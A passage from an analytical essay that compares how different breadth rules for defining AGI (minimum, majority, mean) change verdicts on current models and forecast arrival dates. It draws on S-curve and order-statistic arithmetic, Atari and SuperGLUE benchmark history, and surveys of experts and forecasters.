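The verdicts in this table are the author's reading of the evidence, not published results. They assume that each model is at least as good as GPT-5 in every domain whose required input it accepts. "Open" means that the evidence above is not enough to reach a verdict, though someone may have run a test. The pass mark of 50 was invented for the earlier examples.

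| Rule | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Gemini 4 | Deciding evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging on most tasks | yes | yes | yes | Chatbots already met this in 2023 |
| Mean of the ten domains at least 50 | probably yes | yes | probably yes | GPT-5 had 57, or 51 without hearing |
| At least six domains reach 50 | open | probably yes | probably yes | Vision, working memory and memory retrieval, all at 40 in GPT-5 |
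| At least nine domains reach 50 | probably no | probably no | open | Memory storage and speed, at 0 and 30 in GPT-5; hearing for Fable |
| Weakest domain reaches 50 | no | probably no | open | Hearing for Fable, memory storage for the others |
| Coherence-based average at least 50 | no | probably no | open | Any zero keeps this average below about 38 |
| Full marks in all ten domains | no | no | probably no | Memory and vision; hearing for Fable |
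| Above the median adult on all ten faculties | open | open | open | Needs a human sample on the same tests |
| As good as most experts at most computer tasks | almost, says Mollick | open | open | One professor's trials |
| Better than people at most economically valuable work | open | open | open | Depends on which list of work counts |
| No easy task that it fails | no | no | probably no | Simple everyday questions; speech for Fable |

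Fitted indices have no row, because no value on those scales marks a model as general.

Only the results under the most lenient and the strictest rules are secure. All three models reach the Emerging level under any rule that tolerates a few gaps, and it is very unlikely that any of them has full marks in every domain. Under a rule in between, a single domain can decide the result. GPT-5 fell one domain short of a majority. Astra would reach a majority if it improved on GPT-5 by 10 points in any of the three domains where GPT-5 scored 40, and it would be surprising if it had not done so in at least one. Fable gets no credit for hearing, so it starts with four qualifying domains and needs two more.

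Whether Fable counts as general under the majority rule could depend on add-ons. A perfect speech recogniser would raise its hearing score to 40, because speech recognition carries 4 of the domain's 10 marks. Adding a decent synthetic voice would raise the score above 50. Both are ordinary commercial products, and a grader who counts them would treat Fable, like Astra, as needing only one more domain.

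The averages are less sensitive to a zero in hearing, except for the coherence-based one. If Fable matches GPT-5 outside hearing, its mean is at least 51, and full marks in the other nine domains would raise it to 90. The coherence-based average could not exceed about 38, or about 28 if memory storage were also at zero. It penalises missing hearing as severely as missing memory, although Fable's lack of hearing doesn't affect someone who types to it. Almost everyone would agree that a deaf person has general intelligence, which suggests that a zero in hearing alone shouldn't rule out a machine.

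Mollick says "almost", although the definition behind that answer requires only that AI match most experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. Mollick's stated reason is that AI still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks. But a system with that fault could still match most experts at most tasks. In practice, Mollick seems to apply a stricter rule than the stated one, closer to a minimum standard for the parts of each task.

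One of the trials also shows how hard the depth cut-off is to check. Mollick asked Fable to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year for 20 minutes of human attention a month. Fable screened 22 ideas, read public agendas from 201 local governments and built a service that would tell equipment sales representatives about projects before they went out to bid. Mollick would have been impressed if a team of MBA students had produced the plan in a semester. But he stopped before finding out whether Fable could run the business, and he doubts that it could have done so consistently without help. Fable would therefore pass if graded on its plan, but there are no profits to grade yet.

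The economic row is still undecided because, as the news site EconoTimes noted in October 2026, OpenAI reported no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra. Whether current models can do "most economically valuable work" also depends on the benchmark used. The earlier GPT-5.5 passed most of GDPval's tasks, while Astra completed only about a fifth of the projects on the Remote Labor Index.

Whether a model qualifies also depends on how reliable it must be. Huxiu reports that GPT-6 can work independently for 12 hours if the required success rate is 50%, but for only 70 minutes if it is 80%. If a level required a full day's work without help, GPT-6 would reach it at 50% and fall far short at 80%.

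### How much of the dispute is about the rule?

Two arguments that AGI has arrived use a breadth rule that tolerates gaps. In 2023, before any of these models existed, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that language models already qualified because they could handle so many kinds of topics and tasks despite their flaws. In February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks reached the same conclusion in a comment in *Nature*, reasoning that a general intelligence doesn't have to do everything because no human can.

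In September, Greg Brockman made a looser claim, calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and then welcoming reporters to the AGI era (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, he replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept". He gave no rule for what counts as AGI, so no score could contradict him. Huxiu adds that three OpenAI executives described the company's progress differently: one said it would reach AGI by the end of the year, another said it was 80% of the way there, and Brockman called AGI a spiritual concept.

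Forrester's rule divides AGI into four stages, and a system needs only to be effective within a specific domain and under close supervision to reach the first. GPT-6 Astra meets a definition that Forrester published 13 months earlier, so the consultancy concludes that AGI is here but barely competent. Keeping to a definition written in advance is more disciplined than most of this debate. But the first stage is a weak test of generality, since people usually contrast generality with competence in one domain.

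Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, by contrast, wants a system without obvious gaps. In 2025 he suggested that a team of experts should need a couple of months to find a gap in such a system, whereas one person could find one in the systems of the time within minutes. This adds a time limit to Legg's open-ended search, which makes the test more usable because the testers eventually have to stop.

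Gary Marcus, a psychologist and a long-standing critic of language models, is harder to place. With the policy researcher Miles Brundage, Marcus drew up ten very different tasks and agreed that success at eight would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. According to the AGI Society, Marcus cited this test in replying to Jensen Huang's claim. It is a coverage rule with a threshold of 80%, and it would forgive two complete failures. Yet Marcus is also a co-author of *A Definition of AGI*, which requires full marks in all ten domains. A system could pass the first test and fail the second by a wide margin. (The two are compatible if eight successes count as evidence of AGI and not as its definition.)

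François Chollet and the ARC Prize Foundation use a demanding rule, which defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill that a human can, as efficiently as a human can. They dispute very little about Astra's performance. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, quotes the Foundation's Greg Kamradt calling Astra the best model the Foundation has ever tested and praising how efficiently it learns. But the Foundation says it is not claiming Astra is AGI, and its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", as The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports. This is mostly because the rule covers any skill, and a perfect score on one set of games with fixed mechanics and clear goals is little evidence that a model can learn every skill that people can.

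Sources also disagree about some scores, but most of the differences are too small to change whether a model counts as general. According to The Next Web, *Fortune* compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch post and found five altered figures. Astra's listed hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back, and the score listed for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on FrontierMath fell from 87.8% to 78%. Chollet gave Astra's standard score on ARC-AGI-3 as 66%, while the Foundation's own table has 62.7%. A change of about ten points on research-level mathematics makes no difference under a scheme that caps mathematics at the level of an educated adult. The hallucination rate might matter a little more, since inventing answers lowers the score for memory retrieval, one of the domains that could decide the result under a majority rule.

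The gap between 62.7% and 99.9% is large enough to matter. OpenAI and ARC Prize accept both numbers but disagree about which software belongs to the system under test. Other disputes are about which tasks to include. Huxiu lists four definitions: OpenAI's is based on economic value, Chollet's on efficient learning, DeepMind's on a cognitive profile and Anthropic's on the acceleration of research. People who use different task lists could agree on every score and formula and still give the same model different levels.

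Huxiu also argues that the dispute itself shows AGI hasn't arrived, because it would have ended if a model had really crossed the threshold. That doesn't follow, since people with lenient rules will announce AGI before people with strict ones do, and the two groups can argue for years while the models keep improving. Everyone would agree only when a model satisfied the strictest rule in use, so treating agreement as the test means adopting that rule without defending it.

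Better results would persuade some critics. A model that succeeded at eight tasks on the Marcus–Brundage list would presumably persuade Marcus, and one that experts searched for months without finding flaws would persuade Hassabis. ARC Prize's position will be slower to change, because it adds tasks whenever models catch up. Faisal reports that the Foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas as well as applying known ones.

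## How the rule sets the date when a level is reached

The crossing date is when a system first satisfies a given rule at a given level. A system can satisfy a lenient rule years before any system satisfies a strict one, so a claim about when AGI arrives depends on the rule as well as on progress in AI.

Each domain has its own date of reaching the required standard. Put those dates in order, from *T*₁ for the earliest domain to *T*ₙ for the last. The crossing dates of two of the rules are then easy to find:

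- Minimum rule: *T*ₙ, the last date on the list.
- Coverage rule: *T*ₘ, where *m* is the number of domains that must pass.

Under an averaging rule, an AI reaches a level when its strong domains exceed the standard by enough to make up for the weak ones, so the date depends on how far each domain is from the standard.

Both formulas assume that one system has all the abilities reached so far. That isn't guaranteed, since GPT-5 scored 60 for hearing and Claude Fable 5.2 doesn't accept sound. When different systems lead in different domains, the first system to satisfy the minimum rule on its own may arrive later than *T*ₙ.

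### Ten domains, one year apart

Suppose that the score in each of ten domains follows an S-curve over time:

score = 100 / (1 + e^(−(*t* − *m*)))

This is the curve behind Epoch's index, with time in place of ability. The variable *t* is the date, and *m* is the midpoint, the date when the domain's score reaches 50. The ten midpoints are one year apart, from 2022 to 2031, and the standard is a score of 90. Setting the score to 90 and solving for *t* gives *t* = *m* + ln 9, so each domain passes about 2.2 years after its midpoint. The first passes in 2024.2 (March 2024) and the last in 2033.2.

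| Rule | Crossing date | Domains at 90 by then | Weakest domain's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six of ten domains at 90 | 2029.2 | 6 | 14 |
| Mean of 90 | 2030.9 | 7 | 49 |
| Nine of ten domains at 90 | 2032.2 | 9 | 77 |
| All ten domains at 90 | 2033.2 | 10 | 90 |

The same progress can produce dates four years apart, depending on the rule. When the mean reaches 90, the three weakest domains score about 87, 72 and 49, a total of 62 points below the standard. The other seven domains offset this by scoring a total of 62 points above it.

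The gap between the rules depends on how far apart the domains' dates lie. This table changes the spacing and keeps the middle of the ten midpoints at 2026.5:

| Years between midpoints | Six of ten | Mean of 90 | Nine of ten | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2028.7 | 2028.7 | 2028.7 | 2028.7 |
| 0.5 | 2028.9 | 2029.4 | 2030.4 | 2030.9 |
| 1 | 2029.2 | 2030.9 | 2032.2 | 2033.2 |
| 2 | 2029.7 | 2034.6 | 2035.7 | 2037.7 |

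If all domains improved together, the choice of rule would not affect the date. If ten domains reach the level at evenly spaced times, a rule that requires all ten gives a date four intervals later than a rule that requires six. The majority date hardly changes because it depends on a domain near the middle of the order.

A single late domain delays some rules' dates much more than others. If the last domain's midpoint moves from 2031 to 2041 and the other nine stay a year apart, the dates for six and nine domains don't change. The date for all ten moves by ten years, to 2043.2, and the date for the mean moves by almost five, to 2035.7. If the last domain stayed at zero forever, the mean would approach 90 but never reach it.

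Lowering the standard from 90 to 50 makes every domain pass 2.2 years earlier, so six have passed by 2027 and all ten by 2031. The mean reaches 50 in 2026.5, now before the majority rule is met, because a strong domain can offset weak ones by scoring up to 50 points above the standard instead of 10.

### Uncertain dates

Nobody knows the real midpoints, and this uncertainty makes the minimum rule's expected date even later. Suppose a forecaster expects each of ten domains to pass in 2030, with a standard deviation of 3 years, and the dates follow independent bell curves. The last domain's expected date is then after 2030, because at least one of the ten is likely to have a long delay.

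Cook (2022), in *Order statistics for normal distributions*, gives the integral needed for the calculation. The expected largest of *n* independent draws from a standard bell curve is

*E*ₙ = *n* ∫ *x* Φ(*x*)^(*n*−1) φ(*x*) d*x*

where φ is the height of the curve at *x* and Φ is the share of it that lies below *x*. For ten draws the answer is 1.54 standard deviations, or 4.6 years, so the expected date for all ten domains is 2034.6. The ninth domain to pass has an expected date of 2033.0 and the sixth 2030.4.

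A longer list of domains delays the date when the last one reaches the level, even if every domain has the same prospects. The expected date is 2033.5 with five domains, 2035.6 with twenty and 2036.7 with fifty. Under a minimum rule, splitting domains into finer parts therefore delays the date when AGI counts as reached.

Real domains share causes of delay, such as a shortage of computing power, so their dates aren't independent. Owen and Steck (1962), in *Moments of Order Statistics from the Equicorrelated Multivariate Normal Distribution*, showed how to get the answer for equally correlated quantities from the answer for independent ones. If every pair of dates has a correlation of ρ, each date can be written as

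*T*ᵢ = 2030 + 3 ( √ρ · *S* + √(1−ρ) · *U*ᵢ )

*S* is a delay shared by all ten domains, and *U*ᵢ is a delay specific to domain *i*. Both have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The shared delay moves all the dates equally, so only the specific delays spread them out, and the expected last date is 2030 + 4.6 × √(1−ρ).

| Correlation between dates | Expected date for all ten | Standard deviation of that date |
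|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2034.6 | 1.8 years |
| 0.5 | 2033.3 | 2.5 years |
| 0.8 | 2032.1 | 2.8 years |
| 1 | 2030.0 | 3.0 years |

When the dates for different domains are correlated, the last one is expected sooner but is less certain. Even at a correlation of 0.8, the expected date under the minimum rule is two years later than for any one domain.

The high correlations between benchmark scores don't show which row is right. What matters here is whether a surprise delay in one domain comes with delays in the others. Vision and mathematics might improve in step for years, while long-term memory waits for an invention that neither of them needs. (People's own forecasts, which come next, rarely specify this correlation.)

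### The 57 Atari games

One finished benchmark lets us check this arithmetic. In 2013, researchers proposed a collection of games for the Atari 2600, an old home console, as a test of general competence in learning programs. They score each game on a human-normalised scale, where random play gets 0% and a professional games tester gets 100%, according to Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions*. The results below for DQN and Double DQN come from *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015), and those for R2D2 and Agent57 come from *Agent57* (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020).

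| Rule | Program that met it | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean above 100% | DQN | February 2015 | mean of 241% on 49 games |
| More than half of the games above 100% | Double DQN | September 2015 | 31 of 49 games, median of 115% |
| At least 90% of the games above 100% | R2D2 | 2018 | 52 of 57 games |
| Every game above 100% | Agent57 | March 2020 | 57 of 57 games |

The mean reached the human level five years before the minimum did. When DQN's mean stood at 241%, its median was 93.5%, and it had beaten the tester on only 23 of the 49 games. By October 2017, a program called Rainbow had raised the median to 223% on the full set of 57 games (Hessel, Modayil and colleagues, *Rainbow*, 2017). However, *Fast and Data-Efficient Training of Rainbow* (2021) reports that Rainbow scored above the human on only 40 of 53 games.

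Researchers made progress on the remaining games partly by accepting lower scores on others. *Observe and Look Further* (2018) describes a program that beat an average person on 40 of 42 games, compared with at most 32 for earlier programs, but had lower peak scores than they did on some games.

The majority rule was met before the mean rule in the S-curve example but after it in Atari, because Atari scores, unlike S-curve scores, can exceed 100. DQN scored 2,539% on Video Pinball, 1,708% on Boxing and 1,327% on Breakout, and these three games account for 47% of the sum of its scores. Capping every score at 100% would lower DQN's mean from 241% to 72%.

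The Video Pinball score is high in large part because of the scale. The human tester scored 17,298 points and random play scored 16,257, so every 1,041 points above random play added 100% to a program's score. DQN played far better than the tester, but a game on which the tester barely beat random play shouldn't dominate a measure of general competence.

Researchers noticed the problem. Hessel's team tracked the median and the number of games passed, because a few games such as Atlantis dominate the mean. Badia and colleagues preferred the capped mean, which limits each score to between 0 and 100%, as a better description of general performance. Their comparison with MuZero, a program from 2019, shows why:

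| Measure | Agent57 | MuZero |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4,766% | **5,662%** |
| Median | 1,933% | **2,382%** |
| Capped mean | **100%** | 89.9% |
| Games above the human score | **57** | 51 |
| 5th percentile of its scores | **117%** | 0.03% |

MuZero ranks first by mean and median score, but not by any measure that depends on its weak games. It scored 27,469% on Beam Rider but did no better than random play on Venture. A program that matched its Beam Rider score and played the other 56 games at random would have a mean of 482%.

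The last few games also took most of Agent57's own training. It passed the human score on 51 games within 5 billion frames but needed 78 billion to pass the last one, Skiing. In Skiing, the program gets its reward only at the end of a run, so it has trouble learning that missing a gate early on added to its time. The human tester was also unusually good at Skiing, scoring 92% of the way from random play to the best possible score. A domain may therefore be the last to pass partly because the people in the baseline were strong.

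Programs soon needed far fewer frames to reach the human score on every game. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) reports a program that did it in 390 million.

A different human baseline would have moved the dates more than any change of rule. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) compared Rainbow with human record scores instead of the tester's scores. Against the records, Rainbow's median score was 4.2%, and it beat the record on two games.

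### Language tests where the average came first

Scores on language tests do have a ceiling, but average scores still passed the human average well before systems beat people on every task. On the nine tasks of GLUE, the older collection of language tests mentioned earlier, the best system averaged 88.4 by July 2019, against 87.1 for people, but it beat people on only four, according to Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019), in *SuperGLUE*. Two of the other five took much longer. *Bag of Tricks for Effective Language Model Pretraining and Downstream Adaptation* (2023) reports that Vega v1, which led the ranking on January 1, 2022, was the first system to beat people on either.

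Wang and colleagues built SuperGLUE as a harder replacement for GLUE, with eight tasks. They weighted the tasks equally because they had no fair criterion for weighting them differently. Microsoft's DeBERTa passed the human average on December 29, 2020, as *DeBERTa* (2020) reports. Vega v2 took first place in October 2022, and its scores come from Zhong, Ding and colleagues' *Toward Efficient Language Model Pretraining and Downstream Adaptation via Self-Evolution* (2022). Scores above the human score are in bold.

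| Task | People | DeBERTa (2020) | Vega v2 (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no questions (BoolQ) | 89.0 | **90.4** | **90.5** |
| Questions with several right answers (MultiRC) | 66.9 | **76.0** | **75.3** |
| Missing names in news stories (ReCoRD) | 91.5 | **94.3** | **94.2** |
| How far a writer is committed to a claim (CB) | 97.4 | 96.1 | **98.9** |
| Whether one text implies another (RTE) | 93.6 | 93.2 | **96.0** |
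| Causes and effects (COPA) | 100.0 | 96.8 | 99.4 |
| Whom a pronoun refers to (WSC) | 100.0 | 95.9 | 98.6 |
| Whether a word has the same sense twice (WiC) | 80.0 | 76.4 | 77.4 |
| Average | 89.8 | **89.9** | **91.3** |

DeBERTa was behind people on five of the eight tasks when its average passed theirs. Its leads on the other three tasks add up to 13.3 points and its deficits to 12.6, so its average was only about 0.1 points higher. MultiRC alone accounted for 9.1 of the 13.3 points. Without that task, people's average would have been more than a point higher than DeBERTa's. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) warned at the time that a higher average didn't mean a higher score on every task.

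Nearly two years later, Vega v2 was still behind on three tasks. People had scored 100 on two of them, so a system could match them only with a perfect score. Vega v2 scored 98.6 on the pronoun task, which means it got 2 of 146 answers wrong. A strict every-task rule would have withheld the level for those two answers, which seems to reflect a flaw in the rule more than a missing ability.

The date depends on whether one system has to do every task. OpenCodePapers' *word sense disambiguation on words in context* lists a specialised system at 85.3 on the third task, WiC, in October 2020. That was above the human 80.0 and two months before DeBERTa's average passed the human average. If the best system for each task counted, only the two tasks with perfect human scores would have been left by October 2022.

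A stricter average wouldn't necessarily have delayed the date when a model passed people on SuperGLUE. In *How not to Lie with a Benchmark*, Shavrina and Malykh (2021) ranked the results by geometric and harmonic means and found people back in first place, but mainly because they had also added two diagnostic tests that don't count toward the official score. On all ten tests, people lead even by the arithmetic mean, 89.4 to 88.3. On the eight official tasks, DeBERTa leads by all three averages, because the lowest score on the table is the human one for MultiRC.

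### Where the comparison with general ability fails

Atari and SuperGLUE support the basic arithmetic, but neither provides a number of years to add to a forecast of AGI. The five-year gap in Atari depended on which games were on the list and how much effort researchers put into the hard ones. Badia and colleagues, for example, tested their improvements on a "challenging set" of ten games. Developers of general systems may not know which abilities will come last, and some of those abilities may have no good test yet.

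The Atari programs were also less general than their scores suggest. Researchers used one learning method for all the games but trained it on each game separately, so no single trained player had to switch from Skiing to Pong. People expect a general system to have all its abilities at once. Failing at one game, such as Venture, also doesn't make a program worse at another, such as Boxing, so the weakest-link argument for a minimum rule is less convincing for Atari than for general ability.

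Success on the listed tasks may also be weak evidence of the ability they are supposed to represent. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) observes that presenting GLUE and SuperGLUE as tests of general language understanding suggests that success on them is progress toward a full solution. The DeBERTa paper called its result a milestone toward general AI, but conceded that the model was "by no means" at human level in understanding language, because people are much better at combining what they have learned from different tasks to handle a new one.

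Finally, the Atari list was fixed at 57 games, so no new game could change the date once Agent57 had passed the human score on Skiing. The list of tasks for general ability stays open, so each newly found failure can make the minimum rule's date later, even after someone has announced it. A majority rule is much less affected, since a few extra failures barely change the share of tasks passed.

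## Forecasts made under different breadth requirements

Most AGI forecasts define AGI with a breadth rule, such as "every task" or "90% of tasks". Forecasts with different rules were usually also made by different people in different years, so comparing their predicted dates is a poor way to measure the rule's effect.

### Three thresholds, one group of forecasters

In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) avoided this problem by asking the same people about several thresholds. In the summer of 2018, they approached randomly chosen attendees of three AI conferences, and 164 completed the survey. The questions covered every distinct task that people are currently paid to do, including physical tasks such as plumbing.

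Respondents estimated how many years it would take before AI systems, taken together, could do 50%, 90% and 99% of those tasks at least as well as a typical human. They also gave estimates for two versions in which a single broadly capable system had to do the work. For each version, they gave the number of years until they thought the chance of reaching it would be 10%, 50% and 90%. The table gives the median answers, in years from 2018.

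| Required share of paid tasks | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 10 | 28.5 |
| 90% | 10 | 25 | 50 |
| 99% | 25 | 50 | 99 |
| 90%, by a single system | 15 | 32.5 | 60 |
| 99%, by a single system | 30 | 50 | 100 |

In the first three rows, only the required share changes. Raising it from 50% to 90% added 15 years to the median forecast (from 2028 to 2043), and raising it from 90% to 99% added another 25 (to 2068).

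Progress along an S-curve normally slows near the top. If it took 15 years to climb from 50% to 90%, it would take about 16 more to reach 99%. These respondents expected 25, so they seem to have believed that the last tasks would be unusually hard. The question order may also have widened the gap, because the thresholds were presented in rising order, which could have encouraged people to space out their answers. The answers of 10, 25 and 50 years are suspiciously round.

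The breadth threshold has a large effect on the forecasts, but each forecaster was also very uncertain. For the 90% threshold, the median answers range from 10 to 50 years, depending on how likely the event has to be. The median forecasts for the 50% and 99% thresholds are also 10 and 50 years, respectively.

Requiring a single system added 7.5 years at the 90% threshold. At 99% the two medians are the same, though combining people's full probability curves gives a difference of about 6 years. The mean answers are less trustworthy. They put 90% of tasks at 65 years for many systems and 61 for a single one, which is the wrong way round, since one system that does 90% of tasks satisfies both conditions. A few enormous forecasts are probably to blame. (The researchers treated anything beyond 5,000 years as "never". Fifteen people gave such an answer for 99% of tasks, and five did for 50%.)

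### "Every task" and "all occupations"

AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers, has asked about full automation in two ways. One question is about when machines will be able to do every task, and the other is about when they will be able to do every occupation. These are the dates by which the combined forecasts reach a 50% chance:

| Survey | Every task | All occupations | Gap |
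|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, 352 responses | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| October 2023, 2,778 researchers | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Breadth can't explain why the date for occupations is later than the date for tasks. An occupation is made up of tasks, so an AI that can do every task can do every occupation. The date for occupations should be the same, or earlier if some tasks belong to no occupation. Gruetzemacher and colleagues, who summarise the 2016 survey, say the two questions were worded to be logically equivalent.

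The word "task" presumably brings to mind something with a clear end, such as translating a page, while "occupation" brings to mind a nurse or a judge, whose work includes handling surprises and taking responsibility for the result. Researchers may also find it easier to imagine a machine doing each part of a job than doing the whole job reliably. Neither explanation has much to do with the share of tasks required.

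Whatever the cause, changing a noun moved the forecast date by about 70 years, while raising the requirement from 50% to 99% of tasks moved it by 40 years in the 2018 survey. This is a good reason to distrust estimates of the rule's effect that compare surveys with different wording.

Some wordings don't specify an exact threshold. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a late-2019 survey in which machine-learning researchers gave a 50% chance that by 2060 machines could do "every or almost every task" that humans can do currently. A respondent could read "almost every" as 90% or as 99%, and the 2018 respondents' forecasts for those two thresholds were 25 years apart.

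### Two questions on Metaculus

Metaculus, a forecasting website that anyone can join, has one question about the first "weakly general" AI system and another about the first "general" one. Each question has four conditions, which *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?* lists side by side.

| | Weakly general | General |
|---|---|---|
| Passing as human | A text-only Turing test | A two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, and judges trying to expose the machine |
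| Knowledge and reasoning | 90% on a set of questions about what a pronoun refers to | At least 75% in every subject and 90% on average, on a test of 57 subjects |
| Technical skill | 75th percentile on the SAT mathematics section, from images of the pages | 90% on interview-level programming problems |
| Acting in a world | Exploring all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* in under 100 hours of play | Assembling a detailed model car from instructions |
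| Forecast date | September 2027 | September 2032 |

The date for weak generality comes from a July 2026 copy of Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*. The date for full generality is from March 2026 and comes from the Longterm Wiki's copy of the question.

The knowledge condition for general AI sets both a minimum score for each subject and a minimum average across all 57. A model could pass with 75% in 22 subjects if it scored 100% in the other 35, but it would fail if it scored 74% in any one subject. If more than a quarter of the answers in one subject's answer key were wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would also fail.

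The five-year gap between the two questions' forecasts doesn't measure the effect of a breadth rule, because both questions apply a minimum rule by requiring one system to meet all four conditions. The conditions differ, and only the "general" question involves a robot. Someone who expects slow progress in robotics would give that question a much later date even if the other three conditions were identical.

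Under a minimum rule over conditions, a minor requirement can also keep a question open even if a system has all the intended abilities. The weaker question allows fewer than ten SAT exams in the system's training data, a limit that today's leading models very likely exceed. Forecasters have pointed out that a judge could identify a chatbot by asking for something its developer forbids.

### A panel of experts in 2026

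The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026. The panel includes AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with exceptional forecasting records. Its definition of AGI has several parts:

- The system outperforms the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in an occupation.
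- It does so in every occupation that is mainly non-physical.
- It costs no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour.
- It is commercially available.

This puts a minimum rule on top of a coverage rule. The system may fail 10% of the tasks in each occupation, but it can't fall to 89% in even one. (A footnote to the same post describes something different, a system that beats the top human performance on "the vast majority" of non-physical work tasks. That version would forgive a few whole occupations.)

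The median expert gave 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047, but both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100. Each group put the chance of that at 80%, so the overall chance of AGI reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5). The experts' conditional forecast reaches 50% in 2050 and 75% in 2065, and a straight line between those points reaches 62.5% in about 2057.

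Strictly speaking, the panel forecast when most of its members would agree that such a system exists. Members could recognise the system only some time after it first exists, or be wrong about whether it exists. According to comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the Institute revised an earlier report after readers criticised how it presented a question of this kind.

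The same people also forecast a much easier milestone, an AI that succeeds 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median expert said 2030 and the median superforecaster 2028. Both groups put AGI about 20 years later, but besides greater breadth, the definition of AGI adds a comparison with strong professionals, a cost limit and a vote.

The panel's dates for software look too late. During the survey, the evaluation group METR measured an 80% time horizon of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, meaning it succeeded on 80% of tasks of about that length. The median expert had expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. If the horizon kept doubling every four to four and a half months, the rate two forecasters used in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), it would pass eight hours in about six months. This is a reason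 to treat the panel's later dates with caution, though it doesn't show that 2050 is also too late, since coding may be unusually easy to automate.

### Forecasts by researchers and developers

In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), Adam Khoja, a co-author of *A Definition of AGI*, forecasts the average score on that paper's ten domains. Khoja gives a 50% chance that a company will publicly release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. In a note added later to the essay, Khoja is more confident in these dates because of newer models.

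An average of 95 across ten domains requires at least 50 in each, because a lower score in one would keep the average below 95 even with full marks in the other nine. Khoja and Hiscott expect ordinary engineering to close every gap except long-term memory storage, which they think needs a breakthrough about as large as the first reasoning models of 2024. On their account, models could reach an average of 85 without that breakthrough but not 95, so Khoja's date depends mostly on when memory improves.

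Shane Legg has given a 50% chance by 2028 for what he calls "minimal AGI", an AI that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. Demis Hassabis has recently shortened his forecast for AGI, by which he means human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that he expects it in two to three years, and *Demis Hassabis prévoit l'arrivée de l'AGI dès 2028* (24matins, 2026) gives the dates as 2028 or 2029. "A broad range" sounds more lenient than the test he described in 2025, which required an AI to have no obvious gaps, so it is hard to tell which rule the new forecast uses.

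The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses a series of milestones that grow broader:

- *Automated Coder:* an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.
- *Superhuman AI Researcher:* the company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI.
- *Top-Expert-Dominating AI:* an AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

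*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) contains the group's latest forecasts. All the forecasters think the superhuman researcher will probably arrive in 2027, and they give chances of 35% to 65% that the third milestone will come before 2028. They assume that nobody deliberately slows development much.

Their main evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI was helping with the research. They infer from this that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Their simple extrapolations put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028, and their full model, adjusted to match the 1.7 factor, puts it in February 2027.

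In this view, the breadth rule has little effect on the date because an AI that can do research speeds up the development of every other ability. The step from one field to virtually all of them may then take only months. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts expect two decades to pass between AI completing long software tasks and AGI.

Sorting the current forecasts by date shows how little the order has to do with strictness:

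| Forecaster | Asked | Required of the AI | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35% to 65% chance before 2028 |
| Metaculus users | July 2026 | Pass the four "weakly general" tests | September 2027 |
| Adam Khoja | October 2025 | Average above 95 on ten domains | 50% chance by the end of 2028 |
| Demis Hassabis | 2026 | Human-level cognition across a broad range | 2028 or 2029 |
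| Metaculus users | March 2026 | Pass the four "general" tests | September 2032 |
| Superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Beat strong professionals in every non-physical occupation | 2047, if before 2100 |
| AI experts | April–May 2026 | The same | 2050, if before 2100 |

### Separating the rule from everything else

When the stricter of two definitions is forecast to be met earlier, something other than the rule must explain the whole gap and offset any delay the stricter rule would have added.

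The first and last rows of the table, for example, both cover nearly all cognitive work. The AI Futures Project sets a higher standard of depth, since it compares AI with top experts and the Institute compares it with the 90th percentile. Yet the Project's date is about two decades earlier. The Institute also has requirements for cost, commercial release and agreement among its panel, which could explain some of the delay but probably not 20 years of it. Most of the gap seems to come from the two groups' different beliefs about the pace of progress.

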